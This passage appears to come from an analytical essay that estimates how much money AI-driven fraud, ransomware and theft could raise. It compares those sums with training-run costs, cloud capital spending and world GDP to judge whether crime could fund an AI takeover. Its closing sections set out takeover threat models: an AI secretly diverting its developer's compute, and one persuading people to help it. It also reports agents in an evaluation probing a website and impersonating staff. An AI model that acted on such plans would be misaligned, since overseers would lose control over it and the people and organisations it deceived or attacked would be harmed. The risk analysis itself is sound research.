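Herley (2012) also supplied what may be the best argument for the labor hypothesis. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* starts from the fact that a scammer can send the first message for almost nothing but then has to spend hours on everyone who replies. Most of those people will never pay, and dealing with them takes more work than sending the messages, so a scammer may prefer to hear only from the most credulous.

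In simplified form, it pays to pursue a group of people only if:

share who will pay > cost of pursuing one person ÷ gain from one victim

Suppose a victim yields $2,000 and each conversation takes $20 worth of a scammer's time. To break even, the scammer needs one victim in every 100 conversations. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough.

In a group of a million people where one in 1,000 would pay, a human gang would spend $20 million to collect $2 million, so it leaves them alone. An AI would spend $200,000 to collect the same $2 million. These victims were never part of the human total, so the victim hypothesis is wrong about them. But the group yields only $2 million however cheap the labor becomes. Lower costs make new groups profitable to target, each with a smaller share of people who would pay, so each adds less revenue than the one before. That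 pattern would put b well above 0 but below 1.

### Scam compounds and scams that use AI

Criminals in Southeast Asia act as if extra workers bring in more money. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held in compounds and forced to run online scams. Criminals would have little reason to traffic, house and guard so many people if extra labor brought in nothing.

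The compounds' use of captive workers is strong evidence that labor is worth something, but a worker only has to bring in more than it costs to hold them. If holding a captive costs $10,000 a year, the operator profits from adding one who brings in $15,000, even if the average worker brings in $100,000. A new worker may also take victims from a rival compound, in which case the operator gains just as much but the total for all compounds stays the same. This evidence therefore rules out the extreme version of the victim hypothesis, in which more labor is useless, but doesn't show how fast the total would grow with more labor.

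Chainalysis reported in January 2026 that crypto scams with payments to AI vendors on the blockchain took in $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. AI may not explain the whole difference, because large, well-organized scams have more money to spend on tools and would probably have earned more anyway. A fair test would follow the same operations before and after they bought AI, and compare them with similar ones that didn't.

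The growth in fraud losses is more persuasive. Losses reported to the FBI tripled in four years, and this seems to be mostly because the average victim lost more. Ransomware payments fluctuated over time without growing much. Very large fraud losses often follow weeks of conversation, which AI can carry on. Fraud that depends on long conversations is probably the type of crime for which the labor hypothesis is closest to true, and b might be 0.5 or more there. For bulk spam and data extortion, b seems to be near zero.

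### What the autumn of 2026 can test

Attackers began using AI agents on a large scale in autumn 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked increase in such attacks since September. The agency found that the attackers' software works fast, searches exhaustively and costs little to run. It also found that the attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses and gave criminals no new abilities.

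Attackers had the same methods as before but many more hours to apply them, so the season comes close to isolating the effect of extra labor.

The clearest numbers come from Japan, where the privacy regulator counts reported break-ins that exposed personal data (Xinhua, *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April*, 2026).

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
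| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of reports rose fivefold in a month. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The number of separate attacks may have grown more slowly than the number of reports, because a single break-in at a supplier can lead each of its customers to file a report (*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*, Nippon.com, 2026).

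None of these figures measures income. The count of 260 million people affected by the leaks includes some people several times. At the $200 per record that McGuire assumed in his estimate of cybercrime, the data would be worth $52 billion, but a sudden flood of stolen records should lower the price of each one, and many may never find a buyer. The regulator's count also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, and breaking into a bank may be the quickest way to turn stolen data into money.

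Ransomware figures for the same months are incomplete. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports that leak sites listed a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter. They listed 824 in September, when the NCSC says the rise began, the fewest of the three months. The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in one quarter, and the ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 71 percent in the first quarter to 49 percent in the third. Either easier entry or police breaking up large groups would produce this pattern. Many new groups don't last. Orova, for example, listed 35 victims in August and two in September.

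Criminal income jumped in late October, but nearly all of the known increase came from the Binance theft. That theft took five months of careful preparation, so the increase reflects patience and skill more than the number of attempts.

Ransomware payments in 2026 should help show whether labor or victims limit criminal revenue. Payments ran at about $205 million a quarter in 2025. Suppose that attacks worldwide rose fivefold in the last quarter of 2026, as reports in Japan did in October, and that payments in the first three quarters matched those of 2025. If labor were the only limit, payments would reach about $1 billion in the last quarter and $1.6 billion for the year. With b at 0.3, they would reach about $330 million in the last quarter and $950 million for the year. Later revisions have raised recent ransomware totals by about a tenth, which is too little to obscure that difference.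 Large payments earlier in the year could obscure it in the annual total, so the quarterly figures will be more useful.

For now, the evidence shows that attacks rose sharply and doesn't show that income from them did.

### New weaknesses and better defenses

An AI system that finds flaws no human has noticed may be more worrying than one that only repeats known attacks. It could reach companies that are currently safe, and its success rate might rise along with its number of attempts. The NCSC's December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warns that progress in the most capable models changes the risk calculation for every organization.

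Defenders can look for the same flaws. At the launch of the NCSC's annual report on 3 November, chief executive Richard Horne described software companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The volunteers and companies that maintain Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting the newly found flaws. The warning three weeks later is consistent with this because it concerned old weaknesses that organizations had neglected to fix.

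A fix protects only the organizations that install it, and attackers can act as soon as it is published. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though they can still gain a lot from it. Mistakes matter more for defenders, because a defender's agent could shut down a hospital's network as an attack would, while an attacker's agent that breaks something has only failed at its task.

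However, the AI attacks of autumn 2026 were easy to detect, and the NCSC thought ordinary good security practices would have prevented nearly all of them. Success rates should therefore fall as organizations adopt such practices, unless the attackers' software becomes harder to detect, which the agency thinks may happen.

Fraud can still be stopped after a scammer has persuaded a victim to pay. According to the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, Hong Kong and Singapore have centers where bank staff and police sit together and stop payments before the money leaves. Regulators in Rwanda and Mexico are building AI agents to find scam websites. If a payment is stopped in time, the scammer gets nothing from it, however well the AI conducted the conversation. So far, AI has helped attackers more with reaching victims than with collecting from them.

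### One actor's share of a limited pool

An AI system could earn money from fraud even if total fraud revenue barely grew, because it could take income from human criminals. Fraudsters worldwide receive an estimated $100 billion to $600 billion a year. Suppose an AI of average skill made a tenth as many fraud attempts as all of them combined, and total revenue scaled with the number of attempts raised to the power b, with b at 0.3. Total revenue would rise by about 3 percent, and the AI would collect one eleventh of the new total, or $9 billion to $56 billion a year before costs. If it made as many attempts as everyone else combined, it would collect $60 billion to $370 billion.

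These results count against relying on the victim hypothesis alone, but they assume that an AI could collect payments as easily at that scale as a small gang does. To take even a tenth of the world's fraud revenue, an AI would have to receive money from a huge number of victims through accounts that banks are trying to close, using launderers who would notice how much one customer was sending them. The closest human comparison is the Prince Group's alleged boast of $30 million a day, which would be about $11 billion a year. The group had a conglomerate behind it and years of apparent protection in Cambodia.

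About $10 billion a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a system could make if it used cheap labor for fraud very successfully, which is also what a thief as capable as North Korea might take in a very good year. A shortage of victims doesn't rule out $50 billion, but reaching that amount would require payment channels several times larger than any known criminal has had, and cheap labor doesn't provide those.

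## Comparing the sums with compute budgets and the world economy

With $10 billion a year, an AI system could pay for about 70 training runs a year on the scale of a recent frontier model. But that sum is less than 1.5 percent of what four technology companies plan to invest in 2026, and less than 0.01 percent of world GDP.

### World GDP and the cloud companies' budgets

The $117 trillion that ICAIE used for world GDP in spring 2026 is close enough for this comparison. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes growth as steady but uneven, so the total for 2026 is probably somewhat higher, which would only slightly lower the percentages below.

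Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build much of the world's frontier compute. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals their October forecasts of capital expenditure for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in their January forecasts. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. The comparisons below use the midpoint of the October range, $730 billion.

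Not all of this goes to AI. For example, only about two thirds of Amazon's third-quarter spending was for its cloud business. But the total is larger if capital expenditure includes finance leases and customers' prepayments. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate of nearly $800 billion on that definition. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. If they do, any given sum of criminal money will be more than a quarter smaller relative to their budgets.

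### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

One AI company's revenue is a closer comparison for a single AI system. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that the $81 billion extrapolates about a month of sales to a full year. Anthropic recorded much less revenue in the first nine months of 2026, $33.2 billion, because its sales were growing so fast.

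Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion by its own accounting method and $70 billion by Anthropic's. If a customer paid $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider that kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI would record $80 of revenue for some sales of this kind. By Anthropic's method, the two companies' combined revenue is about $150 billion a year.

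Their spending on compute has grown just as quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. In 2023 the bill was $433 million. The $6.3 billion stolen from Binance would have paid the 2023 bill more than 14 times over but would cover only about eight weeks at the 2026 rate.

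### The cost of one training run

Training is the long computation that turns a large body of data into a working model. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's widely used H100 chip achieves in practice. Then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = 69 million chip-hours

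69 million × $2 = about $140 million

With 30,000 chips, the run would take a little over three months.

The assumed price of $2 an hour is probably too low for a buyer without a long-term contract. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The run would cost $280 million at $4 an hour and $420 million at $6.

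The number of operations is more likely to be too high. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to an OpenAI proposal for limits on AI development in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that this count includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks.

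"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, thinks Anthropic's strongest models could have used more. A run five times as large would cost $700 million at $2 an hour.

The $140 million covers only the final run, not failed runs, data, staff or the experiments researchers use to decide what to train. Anthropic's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, about 125 times the cost of the run, although much of that paid for serving customers.

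Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of why the experiments matter:

software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times as much labor would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. Progress would be ten times as fast only if research compute also grew tenfold. The exponents are assumptions, but the model suggests that an AI system with thousands of copies doing its research would still have to obtain compute to test their ideas.

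### The ratios

The table compares sums from earlier sections with these yardsticks. The Binance figure is for a single theft, and the other sums are yearly.

| Sum | Share of world GDP | Relative to cloud capital expenditure | Relative to OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | Training runs at $140 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for laundered money, $6 trillion | 5.1% | 8.2 times | 40 times | 43,000 |
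| Verafin's headline, $4.4 trillion | 3.8% | 6 times | 29 times | 31,000 |
| Upper reference for fraud and similar crimes, $1 trillion | 0.9% | 1.4 times | 6.7 times | 7,100 |
| Crypto crime without A7A5 (Chainalysis), $61 billion | 0.05% | 8.4% | 41% | 440 |
| Very successful AI fraud or theft, $10 billion | 0.009% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 71 |
| Binance theft, $6.3 billion | 0.005% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 45 |
| Theft at North Korea's usual rate, $2 billion | 0.002% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 14 |

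The result depends far more on what the criminal sums are compared with than on the quality of the crime estimates. The global laundering totals for the same year differ by a factor of a little over four. The four companies' capital expenditure is about 5,000 times the cost of the training run, and world GDP is more than 800,000 times that cost. A writer can therefore make criminal money look dangerous by dividing $4.4 trillion by the cost of a training run, or harmless by dividing one theft by world GDP.

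Dividing $4.4 trillion by $140 million is less defensible than dividing a theft by world GDP, because no actor holds the $4.4 trillion and the total probably counts some of the money twice. The second calculation uses a sum that somebody obtained, but it assumes that a takeover would require spending on the scale of the whole world economy.

### Capturing 1, 5 or 10 percent of a market

The original argument about AI was based on the assumption that a system would capture a small share of criminal revenue. The next table applies that assumption to four totals and then deducts costs. At the illustrative rates used earlier, an AI system would keep about 36 to 80 percent of what it took in.

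| Criminal revenue per year | Left from a 1% share | Left from a 5% share | Left from a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, $820 million | $3–7 million | $15–33 million | $29–66 million |
| Fraud, low estimate, $100 billion | $0.4–0.8 billion | $1.8–4 billion | $3.6–8 billion |
| Fraud, high estimate, $600 billion | $2.1–4.8 billion | $11–24 billion | $21–48 billion |
| Verafin's headline, $4.4 trillion | $16–35 billion | $78–177 billion | $156–354 billion |

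A tenth of all ransomware income would pay for less than half a training run. A hundredth of the world's fraud would pay for at least two training runs, even with the low fraud estimate and high costs. A tenth of the high fraud estimate could match Anthropic's current spending on compute, if the AI system could collect payments on that scale.

Only the amounts in the last row are a large part of the cloud companies' budgets. They are also the least realistic, since they require a share of every trade from drugs to human trafficking, and even of tax evasion.

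Ten percent of the low fraud estimate is $10 billion, the same amount that the evidence on labor and victims suggested for a very successful system. After costs, such a system would have $3.6 billion to $8 billion a year to invest. That would pay for roughly 25 to 57 training runs and equals 0.5 to 1.1 percent of the cloud companies' capital expenditure.

### Why 1 percent of capital expenditure can still be a lot

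One percent of the cloud companies' investment is still a large sum compared with the costs of a single leading AI company, which uses only a small part of that investment itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, when Anthropic was already one of the leading developers. A system with $8 billion a year could have paid about 90 percent of that six-month bill with one year's money.

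Capital expenditure also buys equipment that lasts for years, while renters pay only for the time they use. Google generally expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. A chip that costs $30,000 to buy would cost about $17,500 to rent for a year at $2 an hour. At those prices, $8 billion would rent about 460,000 chips for a year. Buying that many would cost nearly $14 billion, not including buildings and electricity.

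These chips could run copies of an existing model instead of training a new one. If each chip could run ten copies (an invented figure) at about the speed of a human worker, 4.6 million copies could work around the clock. However, current models are not full substitutes for people. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) summarizes a November test of six models on the group's own work tasks, in which none met its standard for an employee.

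Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped computing power equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The 460,000 rented chips would be less than a quarter of what this one supplier delivered in those three months.

### Money that cannot buy chips

All these conversions assume that anyone with $2 can rent a chip for an hour, but chips are scarce even for lawful buyers. Epoch AI reports that demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic as a case study and argues that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the growth of frontier compute.

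Large buyers have reserved much of the future supply. Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing capacity and related infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of the third quarter. A customer without a contract has to compete for what is left. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Anthropic itself did this, and how the high price helped turn a quarterly profit into a loss.

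An AI system spending stolen money would be in a much worse position than Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September and could sign contracts under its own name and raise money openly. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. That is about the total taken in the eight record frauds and thefts.

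Even a rich company can fail to buy the compute it wants. US export controls keep Huawei, a Chinese company, from freely buying the most advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. A secret buyer would face a similar problem if sellers refused its business, and it could not design and manufacture its own chips.

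A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, which few sellers can supply. If no one would rent to the system and it had to buy 30,000 chips at $30,000 each, it would need $900 million upfront, more than six times the rental cost. A shortage of large clusters would limit copies of a finished model less, because separate copies can run in different places.

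The Binance theft was nominally worth 45 training runs, but the $2.6 billion that North Korea might eventually receive from it would pay for only about 19. North Korea would also have to find someone willing to sell it the computing power.

### Takeover as a contest with the world economy

Some people think a takeover would require resources on the scale of an economy, because control over society depends on relative power. A system that openly tried to take over would face governments, armies and companies, many with their own AI systems. It would have to keep its computers running while its opponents tried to cut off the electricity, and it would need people or machines to do physical work. The compute needed to train a good model in 2026 would not be enough to win if its opponents had thousands of times more.

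On this view, criminal income is far too small. If governments spent only 0.1 percent of world GDP on stopping the system, that would be $117 billion a year, about 15 times the $8 billion at the top of the range above. They would probably spend more if they believed they were about to lose control.

Waiting and saving would not necessarily help. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity available for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If an actor's own capacity had stayed the same, its share of the total would have fallen by almost four fifths. To maintain its share by buying more chips, it would need criminal income that grew about as fast as the AI industry, and neither fraud nor ransomware revenue has grown that fast.

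The weak point of this view is that the side with more resources does not always control them. Coup leaders take over the state's army and treasury without having to outspend the state. If an AI system could gain control of important institutions in a similar way, it would not need to match the world economy's resources beforehand.

### Takeover on a small budget

Others think a takeover would need little money, because an AI system could get compute, access and influence without paying for them. It might already be running on its developer's machines. Five percent of Anthropic's annual compute bill is about $2 billion, as much as North Korea steals in a typical year. A system that secretly diverted that share of its developer's computing power would gain as much compute as the stolen money could buy, without having to launder money or find a willing seller. Diverting that much without the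 developer noticing would be hard, but so would stealing $2 billion a year.

A system could also save money by using models that already exist. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best freely available models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. backslashN worries that if small training runs can produce frontier models, proposals to keep AI safe by monitoring the largest computing clusters will miss some of the places where people could train dangerous models.

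AI agents have already tried to gain access without paying for it. In October 2026, agents taking part in an outside group's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they did not reach any private data. The incidents are evidence that AI systems will attempt such intrusions, but much weaker evidence that they would succeed against a well-defended target.

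Falling prices seem to support this view. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI performance, has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to as much as 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. At 13-fold a year, a task that now costs $100 in computing would cost about $8 next year and 60 cents the year after.

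Cheaper AI would help a system a great deal if a takeover required a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a particular kind of network. A sum too small to pay for the attempt in 2026 might be more than enough by 2028. Cheaper AI would help much less if the system needed an advantage over its opponents, because they would pay the same prices and have more money to spend.

The small-budget view therefore depends on the strong assumption that a system with few resources would be so good at hacking, persuasion or planning that people with vastly more compute could neither stop it nor notice it in time. The economy-scale view depends less on the system's ability and more on its opponents recognizing the threat and acting together.

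Both views could be partly right. Lasting control over society probably requires resources on the scale of an economy, but an AI system might take control of those resources instead of buying them. Money could then matter mainly at the start, before the system had much influence. In that case, the relevant sum would be closer to the cost of renting compute and hiring helpers for a year or two than to $730 billion or $117 trillion.

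Crime could decide the outcome of a takeover attempt only if the plan had a cost that the AI could not avoid, probably between tens of millions of dollars and about $10 billion a year, and if sellers would accept the AI's money. Crime would not supply enough for a plan that required hundreds of billions of dollars a year. An AI that could get what it needed by misusing its developer's computers or persuading people to help might have no reason to risk exposure by stealing.
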